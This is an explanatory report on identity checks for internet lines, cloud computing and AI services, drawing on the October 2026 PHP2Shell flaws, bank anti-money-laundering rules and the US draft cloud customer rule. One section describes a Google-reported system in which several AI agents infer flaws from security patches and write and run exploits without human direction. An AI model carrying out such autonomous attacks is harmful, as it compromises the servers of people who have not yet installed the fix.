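# Identity verification for network access and computing as a response to AI-enabled misuse

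## What identity checks on connections and computing are meant to stop

Identity verification means checking that a person is who they claim to be, usually with a government document, a live photograph or a trusted database. Banks do it before they open an account, and phone companies in many countries do it before they activate a SIM card. A know-your-customer (KYC) rule legally requires a business to identify its customers, and often to assess their risk, before it serves them.

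Some governments, researchers and companies want similar checks on people who connect to a network, rent computing power or use a powerful AI model. They hope to deter or trace attacks and fraud that AI makes easier. An AI system can now look for flaws in software, write code that exploits them and try that code on thousands of machines, while the victim may see only a network address. Two events in the autumn of 2026 illustrate this concern, though early reports of one were partly wrong.

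### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs on the servers behind an estimated 70 per cent of websites. On 21 October 2026 its maintainers released emergency fixes for two flaws that researchers nicknamed PHP2Shell. A shell is a program that takes typed commands, so an intruder who opens one can run commands on the server. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) describes both flaws. The first occurs when a request reaches PHP's memory limit at a particular moment. PHP leaves half-prepared data behind and later treats it as valid, which corrupts its memory. In the second, a fatal error leaves PHP pointing at memory from an earlier request, which a later request can then use. Under the right conditions, either flaw can let a stranger run code on the server. On the Apache web server with PHP loaded as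 a module, a request from someone with no account can trigger the first flaw before any of the website's own code runs.

A person noticed the first of the two critical PHP flaws, and two years later people working with AI showed how dangerous it was. According to the PHP Foundation, a PHP developer saw the first signs of this memory problem in 2024, while fixing something else that an outside audit had found. The security team suspected that an attack was possible but found no concrete route to one, could not agree on a fix and let the work stall. On 11 August 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif proved that an attack was possible by reporting a way to run code through the same weakness. OpenAI independently reported the same root cause that day. According to EconoTimes' *AI-Assisted Research Identified One of Two Critical PHP Flaws* (2026), OpenAI said Calif had used the OpenAI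 model GPT-5.6 Sol to identify one of the two flaws. On the day of the release, Constantin (2026) wrote under the headline of *PHP2Shell* that AI had found two critical flaws in 70 per cent of websites, which needs correcting on both who found the flaws and the share of websites affected.

The 70 per cent figure is an estimate of how many websites use PHP, not how many an attacker could break into. The malware-analysis service VirusTotal found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them on versions that no longer receive fixes. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, pointed out that these figures measure PHP's presence on the internet, not the number of confirmed vulnerable systems. Two weeks after the patches, Kaspersky's *PHP2Shell* (2026) put the number of servers without the update at nearly 30 million. That is about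 six times VirusTotal's total for all PHP addresses, so the two companies cannot have been counting the same thing.

The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare saw thousands of attempts to exploit PHP2Shell in the ten hours before the announcement and millions by the following day, but officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan had not seen one succeed, as Constantin reported in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (2026). On 23 October, Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tied an attack on a European government agency to PHP2Shell. It withdrew the statement two days later because it could not confirm how the attackers had first got in, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Another security company, Sophos, wrote on 26 October that the mass exploitation many had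 feared had not yet happened.

Firmer evidence came from honeypots, decoy servers that researchers put online to attract attacks. Adel Karimi of the AI search company Perplexity recorded 35 working shells on unpatched decoys deliberately configured to favour the attacker. The US cybersecurity agency CISA added both flaws to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities on 26 October. Three days later, *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) reported that the monitoring firm GreyNoise had seen at least six successful exploitations.

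The most serious account came from the security firm Dream, which described a suspected Chinese group combining PHP2Shell with a Linux flaw to take full control of firewalls. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) reported 25 captured machines and called the method AI-assisted. Two of the machines belonged to a body affiliated with the US government, as Arghire noted in *China-Linked Hackers Exploit PHP2Shell to Root Firewalls* (2026). Dream is the only source for this account. Together, the October reports are evidence of a handful of real intrusions among an enormous number of attempts. The number of known intrusions may grow, since victims often discover or disclose a breach weeks or months afterwards, as the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly told Information Age in *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild* (2026).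 On 3 December, Irei was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) whether the profession had overreacted.

### The attack system that Google found

The second event is closer to what advocates of identity checks have in mind. On 16 November Google published *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a report by its Threat Intelligence Group on criminals and states using AI. Google's researchers had found an exposed server hosting a system they called exploit_agent. According to Otto's *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (2026), the system compares the code of widely used software before and after each security patch to infer which flaw the patch closes. It then drafts an exploit and runs it, with several AI agents sharing the work and no person directing the steps. It targets machines whose owners have not yet installed the update.

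Google's analysts believe this was the first attack to run from start to finish without human involvement, though they can judge only from what they have observed. *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that some AI-written exploits failed, that the tools left traces defenders could recognise, and that Google did not disclose how many organisations the system had broken into. John Hultquist, the group's chief analyst, said that attackers were mostly still going after known, unfixed flaws, "just with much greater speed and scale". Google also counted 22 exploited zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker) in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025, although the increase does not by itself show that AI caused it.

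Google could not name the operators. Its researchers inferred from comments in the code that they spoke Russian, and the stolen data on the server suggested that the targets were French media, entertainment and education sites. Identity records are supposed to help investigators get from such clues to a specific person. Otto describes a configuration file that showed the user where to enter API keys, the codes by which a program charges its requests to somebody's account, so at least part of the operation could have run through an AI company that keeps customer records. But the system also used locally hosted models, for which there is no account to check. Even when there is an account, it may belong to a victim. Google found criminals reselling stolen access to AI services and running models on hijacked cloud accounts, in some cases adding more than $100,000 to a victim's bill in a day.

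### Four places to put a check

Identity checks can apply to phone or internet lines, rented servers or chips, AI model accounts, or the websites a person visits. The company providing each service sees different information, which limits what its records can prove.

A phone company or internet provider knows who pays for a line and which network address that line had at a given moment. Almost everything a person does online passes through such a line, so an identity check here has the widest reach. But it often can't single out one person, because everyone in a household, café or office may share the same line. Mobile networks often put many subscribers behind a single public address, so an investigator needs the exact time and the port number (a finer label on each connection) to tell them apart. Most traffic is also encrypted, so the provider can rarely distinguish an attack from ordinary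 use such as streaming a film.

Cloud companies rent out servers, storage and chips over the internet, a business called infrastructure as a service (IaaS). Attackers want servers to launch their tools from and to store what they steal. Anyone who trains or runs a large AI model needs computing power, or compute, which here mostly means specialised chips. The provider knows who pays, how much they use and for how long, but usually knows much less about what they use it for.

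An AI company that runs its own model can see the requests users send, but the text of a request may not show whether it is misuse. A prompt asking for memory flaws in PHP could come from an auditor at Calif or from the operator of exploit_agent. Knowing who sent it would help the company tell them apart, which is the best reason for the company to check identity. These checks don't cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own hardware.

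A website can ask visitors to prove their age, or account holders to prove that they are real people. Matthews mentions state-backed groups using AI to create false online identities and political content, and a check on who may post is aimed at these groups. Such a check would not stop an attack through a flaw like PHP2Shell, where a request can take over the server before the site's own code runs, and therefore before any login page or identity check appears.

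### How a remote document-and-selfie check works

Most online services cannot check a customer's identity in person, so they check a document and a face through the phone's camera. The customer first photographs a passport, driving licence or identity card. Software reads the printed details and, on a passport, the two lines of letters, digits and chevrons at the foot of the photo page, which include check digits. To calculate a check digit, the software multiplies the characters' values by 7, 3 and 1 in rotation, adds up the results and keeps the last digit of the sum. A birth date of 27 July 1952, written as 520727, gives 35 + 6 + 0 + 49 + 6 + 7 = 103, so the check digit must be 3. This catches a misread character or a careless forgery, but it will not stop a competent forger, because the formula is public.

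A passport's chip is better evidence than a photograph of the passport. The chip stores the holder's details and portrait and a digital signature from the issuing state, and many phones can read it. If someone alters the data, the signature no longer matches. A service that accepts only photographs has to look for signs of tampering, such as an uneven font or a hologram that does not catch the light.

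Next the customer takes a selfie or a short video. A liveness test is meant to rule out a printed picture, a replayed recording or a computer-generated face, and may involve asking the customer to turn their head or flashing colours from the screen. The software converts the selfie and the document portrait into lists of numbers, measures how similar the lists are and accepts the match if the score passes a threshold. A higher threshold keeps out more impostors but also rejects more genuine customers, so many services send doubtful cases to a human reviewer. The service may then compare the name and document number with other records, such as sanctions lists or registers of stolen passports.

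An identity check can leave a record of the person's name, birth date, document number, images of the document and face, the numerical face template, the result, and the time and network address of the session. Often a specialist verification company runs the check and sends the service the result, sometimes with copies of the data. Either or both companies may keep the record, and contracts and data-retention law determine for how long. The record shows that someone with this document and apparently this face was present at sign-up. The service has to use its own logs to establish who used the account later.

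### Four effects and what each one needs

Arguments for identity checks often run together four effects that depend on quite different conditions.

Deterrence works on people who would act only if they could not be identified. For it to work, they have to believe that the identity record is accurate, that an investigator will connect it to the act, and that a court can reach them. A teenager defrauding strangers in the same country may well believe all this, but a group working for a foreign government has little reason to.

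Before any harm occurs, a provider can compare each applicant with a list of sanctioned or banned people and refuse those who appear on it. This requires a good list and the applicant's real name. If the customer is a company, the provider also needs to know the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls it. The check does not stop first-time offenders or people whom investigators have never identified, such as the operators of exploit_agent.

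Tracing needs no list, because it starts from an attack and works backwards. Investigators have to find the address or account behind the attack, obtain logs that link it to a customer at that moment, and get the customer's record, often from another country. The record then has to name the right person. A failure at any of these four steps ends the search. If each step independently succeeded 80% of the time, the whole trace would succeed about 41% of the time (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). The 80% figure is invented, but the calculation shows why a very good identity check adds little where logs are missing or a foreign provider does not answer. SC Media UK reported that a decoy network in Delft recorded PHP2Shell requests from more than 600 addresses in 70 countries. Any of those addresses might belong to a machine that the attacker had hijacked.

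Linking means recognising that several accounts belong to one person, so that somebody banned under one account cannot simply open another. It does not require a name, and some cryptographic credentials aim to prove that a holder is one distinct person without revealing who. But it does require comparing each newcomer with everyone already enrolled, so even small error rates matter. If face-matching software confuses two strangers once in a million comparisons, it will rarely make a mistake when matching one selfie to one passport, but it will return about ten false matches for every new customer when searching ten million stored faces for a duplicate. Linking accounts at different companies also requires the companies to share an identifier, which creates a privacy problem.

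### Anonymity and pseudonymity

People act anonymously when they attach no name to what they do. A pseudonym is a lasting name that is not tied to a legal identity, so others can recognise the person using it and judge them on their past conduct. Employees who report wrongdoing, people hiding from a violent partner, dissidents under governments that punish criticism, and people with an embarrassing medical question want one or the other. Many others have nothing to hide but do not want a copy of their passport in a database that a thief might break into.

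Identity checks can still allow people to use pseudonyms in public. For example, a forum can check a user's passport and let them post under an invented name. Other users know only the pseudonym, but the forum, its verification company, a court that orders disclosure, and anyone who breaks into the records can learn the user's legal name.

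## Bank customer checks, the model for the proposals

Banks have had to identify their customers for decades, and people who want similar checks for computing usually start from that example. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) drew on it in proposing that the US government make sellers of computing power identify their heaviest users. The bank rules have produced much weaker results than their popularity as a model would suggest.

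Congress built the US system in stages. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 made banks keep customer records and report cash transactions above $10,000, a threshold never adjusted for inflation. In 1986 Congress made money laundering, or disguising the source of criminal money, a federal crime. Banks strongly resisted a general duty to investigate their customers until the attacks of 11 September 2001, according to *Anti-Money Laundering* (Judge and Kashyap, 2024). The USA PATRIOT Act, passed that autumn, imposed the duty and extended the system to terrorist financing. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau, administers the system and receives the banks' reports. Its *Interagency Interpretive Guidance on Customer Identification Program Requirements under Section 326* identifies that section of the PATRIOT Act as the basis of the customer identification rule.

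### One company opens an account

Suppose a small firm called Larkfield Data, which tidies up sales records for shops, wants a business bank account. Three people own 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the firm. The bank follows its customer identification program, its written procedure for collecting, checking and keeping customers' details. *Customer identification program requirements for banks*, in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal regulations, sets out what the program must currently contain at a minimum.

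Before opening the account, the bank must obtain Larkfield's name, physical address and taxpayer number. It must then verify them within a reasonable time, which can be after the account opens. It may check documents such as certified articles of incorporation or a business licence. It may instead compare Larkfield's answers with a credit agency's files or a public database, or ask another bank for a reference. The legal standard is a "reasonable belief" that the bank knows who the customer is. Each bank sets its procedures according to the risks it sees.

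A company can hide the people behind it, so a separate 2016 rule requires the bank to identify the beneficial owners, meaning everyone who holds at least 25 per cent of the company, plus one person who runs it. The bank collects and verifies the names, birth dates, addresses and identification numbers of Larkfield's two larger owners and its manager. It doesn't need the third owner's details. If five friends held 20 per cent each, the bank would have to identify only the manager. The bank may generally accept the company's word about who its owners are, unless it has reason to doubt it.

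The bank next checks the customer against government lists of known or suspected terrorists and, in practice, against sanctions lists. It must also understand the "nature and purpose" of the relationship so that it can build a risk profile (Code of Federal Regulations, *Customer identification programs for banks, savings associations, credit unions*, 2018). Larkfield tells the bank that it expects about $40,000 a month from a dozen shops, nearly all by bank transfer.

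The eCFR requires the bank to monitor the account once it is open and keep the customer's details up to date. Suppose that in the fifth month someone deposits $9,500 in cash at each of four branches and wires the total abroad the next day. No single deposit reaches the $10,000 reporting threshold, but splitting deposits to stay below it is itself a crime. The bank's software flags the pattern and an employee reviews it. If the employee finds no innocent explanation, the bank sends FinCEN a suspicious-activity report, normally within 30 days, and must not tell Larkfield. A report does not automatically freeze the money or start an investigation.

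If the bank had failed to verify Larkfield at the start, staff would have followed its procedures on when to refuse the account, what use to allow in the meantime, when to close it and when to file a report. The bank must keep Larkfield's identifying details for five years after the account closes. For any document it relied on, it must record the type, number, place of issue and dates, and keep that description for five years, but the rule doesn't require it to keep a copy.

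### How much criminal money the system catches

The policy researcher Ronald Pol gives the harshest assessment, concluding in *Anti-money laundering* (2020) that the whole policy has an impact of less than 0.1 per cent on criminal finances. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), Pol divides the roughly $3 billion that authorities intercept in a year by an estimated $3 trillion in criminal proceeds. Pol also compares the $3 billion with more than $300 billion in compliance costs, which means businesses spend over a hundred dollars for each dollar recovered.

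Pol warned that the data are poorly validated and the findings "cannot be definitive". Pol's earlier article, *Uncomfortable truths?* (2018), described the share of criminal funds seized as only an "interim proxy" for effectiveness. Still, large errors in the inputs would not change the conclusion. If criminals earned a third of what Pol assumed, the intercepted share would still be only 0.3 per cent. The cost comparison depends on compliance costs rather than criminal earnings, and estimates of those costs vary. Judge and Kashyap cite an industry survey that put them at $274 billion worldwide in 2022, while the Basel Institute on Governance's *Anti-money laundering* (2025) gives $206 billion for financial institutions in 2023. The lower figure is still almost 70 times Pol's $3 billion.

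Other estimates of the seized share are higher but still small. According to Judge and Kashyap, the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) put it at 0.2 per cent in 2011. That calculation used a figure of $1.6 trillion laundered in 2009, which was a best estimate from a review of earlier studies, according to the summary of UNODC's *Estimating Illicit Financial Flows Resulting From Drug Trafficking* (2011).

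Europol's *Criminal asset recovery in the EU* is better documented. Europol, the EU police agency, asked national asset recovery offices what they had frozen and confiscated between 2010 and 2014, and compared the answers with an academic estimate that illicit markets generated €110 billion a year. Authorities froze 2.2 per cent of that, about €2.4 billion a year, and finally confiscated 1.1 per cent. The confiscation figure is less reliable because only 15 offices supplied estimates. Agence Europe's *EU law enforcement agencies still only succeed in recovering a tiny proportion* reported more recent EU estimates of criminal profits, ranging from €92 billion to €188 billion. The same seizures could therefore be about twice as large a share of profits under the lowest estimate as under the highest.

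The most favourable recovery figure comes from *PM Lawrence Wong at the Financial Action Task Force Plenary* (Wong, 2024), in which Singapore's prime minister cited Interpol data showing a rise from less than 1 per cent to about 3 per cent in a decade. He also cited illicit proceeds of $2 trillion to $3 trillion a year. Three per cent of that would be $60 billion to $90 billion, at least twenty times the amount Pol used, so the two figures cannot measure the same kind of recovery.

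### Whether seizures are the right test

Judge and Kashyap also call the system's performance on this measure abysmal, but they point out a flaw in the measure. Seizures could be low because the system deters criminals from using banks at all, while a useless system might seize large sums simply because so much dirty money passes through the banks.

But strong deterrence should also make laundering rarer, or lead launderers to charge more for the greater risk. Nazzari and Reuter (2025), in *How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work?*, reviewed the research and found no evidence that laundering is declining or becoming harder or more expensive. Nobody has a reliable count of laundered money, so their finding doesn't prove that deterrence is absent. However, defenders of the international control system have not shown that it deters laundering, though it has existed for more than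 thirty years.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets the international standards and grades countries on them, blames poor implementation. Its executive secretary, David Lewis, made this case shortly before Pol's paper came out (*Keynote speech by David Lewis*, 2019). He credited the standards with tens of thousands of investigations a year, accepted that confiscation could be as low as 1 per cent, and argued that no open banking system can catch every bad transaction. In a later talk (*Speech by FATF Executive Secretary, David Lewis*), he cited New Zealand's success in recovering assets as proof that the standards work when a country applies them well.

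The FATF's own grades partly fit that explanation. By 2022, 76 per cent of countries had satisfactory laws, up from 36 per cent in 2012, yet 97 per cent of the 120 countries assessed had low or moderate ratings for preventing laundering in the private sector (FATF, 2022). But Pol argues that if nearly every country fails to implement a policy properly, the design may be at fault, and calls the habit of blaming banks "a convenient fiction". One good result from New Zealand can't settle this, especially since recovering assets is the work of police and courts, and so provides little evidence of what bank customer checks contributed.

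Customer checks depend partly on banks' own incentives. Launderers can be profitable customers, as the Global Anticorruption Blog's *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (2025) notes in summarising Nazzari and Reuter. Fines have not reliably hurt the share prices of the banks that served them. TD Bank pleaded guilty in October 2024 and faced more than $3 billion in penalties after leaving $18.3 trillion in transactions unmonitored. Its anti-money-laundering programme had looked adequate on paper, according to The Regulatory Review's *Are Anti-Money Laundering Regulations Effective and Worth the Cost?* (2026).

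The evidence is better on tracing. Judge and Kashyap write that 72 per cent of staff whom the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) surveyed at six agencies had used bank reports in existing investigations between 2015 and 2018. The criminal branch of the US tax service found that over three years more than 83 per cent of the cases it recommended for prosecution had a main subject with a related filing. That second figure somewhat overstates the reports' usefulness, because banks file reports on large cash transactions even when nothing looks wrong, and a filing may not have helped anyone.

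Financial firms filed just over 60,000 suspicious-activity reports in 1996 and 3.6 million in 2022. A bank can be punished for missing a case but risks little by reporting an innocent customer, so it has good reason to report when in doubt. Lewis conceded that police record only a small fraction of reports as useful. GAO analysts concluded that the effectiveness of US efforts against illicit finance is unknown, because the agencies have no overarching joint goal and do not collect the performance data needed to measure it.

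### Customers whom banks turn away, and the files they keep

The same fear of penalties leads some banks to drop whole groups of clients, a practice known as de-risking. A charity that sends money to a war zone may earn a bank a few hundred dollars a year, while checking its payments costs more than that and a single mistake could bring a fine. The bank saves money by closing the account, even if the charity is honest. The legal scholar George Pavlidis, whose work is summarised in The Regulatory Review, criticises such closures as disproportionate and also objects to burdensome demands on non-profit organisations. Banks also commonly cut ties with entire low-income countries. The Global Anticorruption Blog reports that South Sudan has had trouble obtaining international finance because it cannot meet the FATF's standards, and that its development aid has fallen.

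The FATF advises banks to match their checks to the risk and accept some failures. That is sensible, but a bank manager who follows the advice gets the blame when a customer rated low-risk turns out to be a launderer. Judge and Kashyap describe a tension between catching criminals, protecting civil liberties and keeping financial services open to everyone. They think there is room to improve on all three before hard trade-offs become necessary.

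Customers who do get an account leave identity details with the company, and thieves want them. In May 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed overseas support staff to copy customer data, including images of identity documents, partial Social Security numbers and account balances. Coinbase said the theft affected less than 1 per cent of its monthly users. Ben Geudens, a newsletter writer who opposes these rules, uses the case in *How KYC and AML laws fuel identity theft in the AI age* to argue that compulsory checks create the collections of data that thieves target. Customers whose identity details are stolen cannot change their birth date or face as they could a password.

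Some of this exposure is avoidable under existing law. US rules require a bank to record a description of the passport it saw, and Geudens acknowledges that neither US nor EU law universally requires scans or selfies. Companies keep the images as convenient proof for auditors. Governments also lose data. In 2020 reporters obtained more than 2,500 leaked FinCEN documents, most of them suspicious-activity reports, which named people no court had convicted.

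### The law on records held by someone else

The American Civil Liberties Union and the banking industry challenged the Bank Secrecy Act soon after it passed, under the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects people against unreasonable searches. In California Bankers Association v. Shultz (1974), the Supreme Court upheld the act. The majority reasoned that requiring a bank to keep records was not a search because the government would still need legal process to see them. The Court also held that the automatic reports on large domestic cash transactions did not violate the banks' own rights. It did not decide whether the reports violated depositors' rights, because the depositors who sued had not shown that they had made any such transactions. Two justices in the majority warned that significantly extending the reporting duty would raise serious constitutional questions.

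United States v. Miller (1976) concerned customers' rights in their bank records. Federal agents investigating an illegal whiskey distillery had used subpoenas, without a warrant, to get Mitch Miller's cheques, deposit slips and statements from two banks. The Court held that Miller had no protected interest in these documents because they were the banks' business records and a depositor takes the risk that the bank will pass information on. Lawyers call this the third-party doctrine. Congress limited its effect in 1978 with the Right to Financial Privacy Act, which in many cases gives customers notice and a chance to object when a federal agency wants their records. That protection does not cover suspicious-activity reports.

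Carpenter v. United States (2018) limited the reach of Miller. Investigators had obtained 127 days of a robbery suspect's phone-location records from phone companies without a warrant. The Court held, by five votes to four, that obtaining seven days or more of such records is a search and generally requires a warrant. The majority stressed how completely the records reveal a person's movements and that a phone produces them without its owner choosing to share anything. It also said it was leaving Miller in place.

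Lower courts have followed that statement in cases about financial records. Federal appeals courts refused to extend Carpenter to customer records at Coinbase in United States v. Gratkowski (2020) and Harper v. Werfel (2024), and the Supreme Court declined to hear the second case in 2025. A customer's name, address and payment details at a cloud company most likely fall under Miller too. The Stored Communications Act already lets investigators obtain basic subscriber details with a subpoena. A log of where a customer connected from over several months is closer to the records in Carpenter, and a court could well treat it differently.

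### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The United States has been loosening its rules. A law that took effect in January 2021 required FinCEN to build a national register of beneficial owners, which would have given investigators a source besides the company's own statement to its bank. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted companies formed in the United States, so a firm like Larkfield no longer has to report its owners to the register. FinCEN has also delayed investment advisers' anti-money-laundering programme and reporting duties until 1 January 2028.

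In April 2026 FinCEN proposed a broader rewrite, *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026). It would judge a bank on whether its programme produces useful information for law enforcement, "rather than mere technical compliance" (FinCEN summary, 2026). Examiners would separate flaws in the programme's design from failures in running it (FinCEN fact sheet, 2026). Banks would have more freedom to concentrate on risky customers, and regulators would act only on serious or systemic failures, after consulting FinCEN. The proposal responds to the complaint about box-ticking, but it depends on somebody being able to measure usefulness, and the GAO analysts found that the agencies were not measuring it.

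The European Union is centralising its system of customer checks. A new Anti-Money Laundering Authority in Frankfurt began work in July 2025 and took over the European Banking Authority's anti-money-laundering role at the start of 2026. A single set of customer-check rules will apply directly in every member state from July 2027, replacing much of the national law that now varies between them.

### What carries over to computing

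A cloud company could copy most of Larkfield's account opening by collecting the same details, asking about owners, comparing names with the same lists and keeping the results for as long. People could also evade its checks in the same ways, such as by keeping an ownership stake just under 25 per cent or having a front man sign for them. The company should also expect people it screens out to move to providers with weaker checks. Judge and Kashyap observe that when banks tightened up, launderers moved to whichever channel had the weakest controls, and that Treasury's 2013 guidance on cryptocurrency businesses had little effect for years because so little enforcement followed.

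Monitoring is much harder to copy. A bank sees the amount and date of every payment and usually the other party, and it can compare them with what the customer said the account was for. Larkfield's cash deposits looked odd because the bank knew that shops normally paid Larkfield by transfer. Egan and Heim think that cloud providers are a workable checkpoint for very large AI projects because they have usage records. The training organisation BlueDot Impact suggests that a provider could report a developer who uses far more computing than its stated project needs. Such reporting would not expose an attacker who rents three ordinary servers and describes the business as software testing. An internet provider has even less to compare usage with, since it doesn't ask what a line is for.

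## Cloud customer identification in the United States and India

Two governments have tried to apply bank-style identity checks to rented servers. The US Commerce Department published a detailed draft rule in January 2024 but has apparently never brought it into force. India's cybersecurity agency issued an order in April 2022 that took full effect that September. Several virtual private network (VPN) companies removed their servers from India rather than comply. A VPN sends a customer's traffic through the company's server, so websites see that server's address instead of the customer's.

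### The orders behind the US proposal

On 19 January 2021, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US cloud companies to verify the identities of their foreign customers. The order responded to foreign hackers who were renting American servers to steal secrets and attack American infrastructure. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Deterring the Abuse of U.S. IaaS Products* explains that these hackers open accounts, use them quickly and abandon them before anyone can investigate. Some rent through layers of resellers, which makes them harder to identify.

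The department asked for views in September 2021 and received 21 comments. President Joe Biden then expanded the task with Executive Order 14110, a broad order on AI signed on 30 October 2023. It would require cloud companies to report foreigners who used their machines to train certain large AI models, and to make their foreign resellers check customers' identities too. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls, covered both orders in one proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), published on 29 January 2024.

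### Who would check, and what they would collect

The proposal covers any American person or company that rents out processing, storage or networks on which customers can run software they choose. This includes free trials, virtual servers that share a machine, and whole machines rented to one customer. Egan and Heim had suggested checking only the heaviest users of computing power, but the Commerce Department set no minimum, so even someone renting a five-dollar server could need an identity check. US resellers count as providers, but foreign subsidiaries of US companies do not.

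A foreign reseller is a person or company abroad that opens an account with a US provider to rent the service out again. US providers could work only with foreign resellers whose customer identification programs met the same standard. A provider would have to end the relationship within 30 days if it knew that a reseller had failed to fix a problem.

Suppose a design studio in São Paulo wants to rent a server from a company in Texas. Before opening the account, the company would have to obtain the studio's name, main address, country of incorporation, email address and phone number. It would also need to know where the studio planned to use the server, and to collect payment details such as a card number or cryptocurrency wallet. Each time the studio signed in to manage the account, the company would log the IP address, date and time.

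The provider would need similar details for the studio's beneficial owners, using the banks' 25 per cent threshold, and for anyone else with substantial control over the studio. It would verify customers and owners to the banks' "reasonable belief" standard. It would keep the records for at least two years after the account was closed or last used, compared with five years after closure at a bank.

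Commerce left out national identity numbers because commenters in 2021 had persuaded it that checking them would be burdensome and unnecessary. The sign-in log might help an investigator more than a name, since a hacker who gives a false name still has to connect from somewhere. But the minimum list omits the address that the provider assigns to the rented server, which is the one a victim sees. The provider would know that address while the server was running, but an investigator a year later could get it from the company only if it had chosen to keep it.

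### How to tell that a customer is American

The 2021 order concerns foreigners, so a provider must first determine which customers are foreign. Under the proposal, US citizens, lawful permanent residents, organisations formed under US law and anyone located in the United States count as American. If the customer and all its beneficial owners meet this definition, the remaining identification duties do not apply. Larkfield Data, the invented firm that opened a bank account, would be exempt from those duties if all its owners lived in Ohio. If the partner who owns 30 per cent were a Canadian living in Toronto, the provider would have to collect and verify that partner's details.

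The department's explanation of the proposal conflicts with the draft text on how much proof a provider needs. According to the explanation, providers would not have to verify the identity of American customers. Under the draft text, they would have to use "reasonable due diligence" to establish the true identity of anyone who claimed to be American. The other duties would stop applying only after the provider had verified the claim, using the same procedures as for foreigners.

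The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade group made up mostly of small and medium-sized hosting, cloud and domain companies, argued that providers would have to check every customer to identify the foreign ones. It is right about the draft text, because a provider facing civil or even criminal penalties would be unwise to accept an Ohio address and a card number as proof that a customer is American.

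A looser test would be easy to cheat. The Institute for Security and Technology warned in *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Regulation* that hackers could sign up through American front men, or invent an American persona and support it with a US network address. A strict test would collect identity details from millions of Americans the order was not aimed at, while a lenient one would exempt any attacker willing to lie about being American. Commerce asked the public whether its list of data would let providers tell the two groups apart.

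### Reports on foreign AI training

A provider would also have to tell Commerce within 15 days of learning that a foreign person was using its machines to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The report would identify the customer and give the estimated number of calculations, the start and finish dates, the type of chip, and the customer's precautions against theft of the model.

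A provider could not avoid the reporting duty by choosing not to find out, because knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable. In one of the department's examples, a US company invests in a foreign firm and pays partly in credits for computing time. The US company must report the deal if it has reason to believe that the firm will use the credits to train such a model.

Commerce did not say how large a model had to be. It planned to publish the technical conditions later, possibly including an amount of computing power, and to update them as the technology changed. The coalition objected that until then almost any AI model might count, since even a program that generates phone numbers could help an attacker. It also argued that the department could not lawfully set binding conditions without first inviting public comment.

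Another dispute was over how much providers would have to learn about their customers' work. The coalition said that its members could not monitor what customers ran and would have to rely on what customers told them. But on the proposed annual form, each provider would describe the tools it uses to detect relevant training runs, which would give a company with no such tools good reason to buy some.

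How intrusive they became would depend on the conditions Commerce chose. Billing records already show how much computing a customer uses, but not whether the finished model is good at finding software flaws. A threshold based on the amount of computing would therefore require much less inspection than one based on what the model can do.

### The exemption and the special measures

Providers could apply to replace the identity checks with an approved program for preventing abuse. Staff would watch for warning signs listed in the program, such as suspicious identity details or unusual account activity, and might respond by monitoring the account, suspending it or notifying the police. The Commerce Secretary would decide on each application after consulting defence, justice, homeland security and intelligence officials. Providers that helped investigators voluntarily, or joined an industry group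 that shares data on threats, would have a better chance of approval. Exempt providers would still have to file the reports on AI training, and the Secretary could revoke an exemption at any time.

The Institute for Security and Technology preferred this alternative. It expected identity checks only to inconvenience capable state hackers, but thought that providers working together could make cloud services harder for attackers to use over time. One clear advantage of watching behaviour is that it can expose an attacker who has a flawless false identity or has taken over an honest customer's account. Under the proposal, however, a small company could not easily predict whether its program would satisfy the Secretary.

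The special measures would let Commerce bar or restrict the accounts of a particular foreign person, or of everyone in a country where many people were misusing US cloud services. It would first weigh the harm to American companies and legitimate customers. A measure would last up to a year unless the department renewed it. Under the draft text, providers would have at least 180 days to comply, and hackers who abandon servers within days could easily move elsewhere in that time. The measures would work better against a reseller that had served criminals for years and wanted to stay in business.

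### What the checks would cost, and who would pay

Commerce estimated that between 25 and 1,837 firms would have to comply, at a combined cost of between about $271,000 and $171.7 million a year. It assumed that each identity check would take 20 minutes and cost $39, and that each firm would open between 100 and 1,000 new foreign accounts a year. In the low estimate, 20 firms run checks on a total of 2,000 accounts a year, which is too few for a market that includes the world's largest cloud companies. Commerce did not estimate the benefits in dollars because it lacked the data.

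The coalition's figures are too high. It cited a survey in which banks spent between $500 and $4,500 on each customer review and took one to seven months, but those reviews can involve far more work than checking someone who wants to host a website. One of the coalition's members gave a more useful figure. It estimated that a smaller company would need at least a year of dedicated engineering and more than $1 million to set up a program. Commerce had allowed 80 hours of a manager's time, worth $9,440. Even if the member exaggerated tenfold, Commerce's figure would still be about ten times too low.

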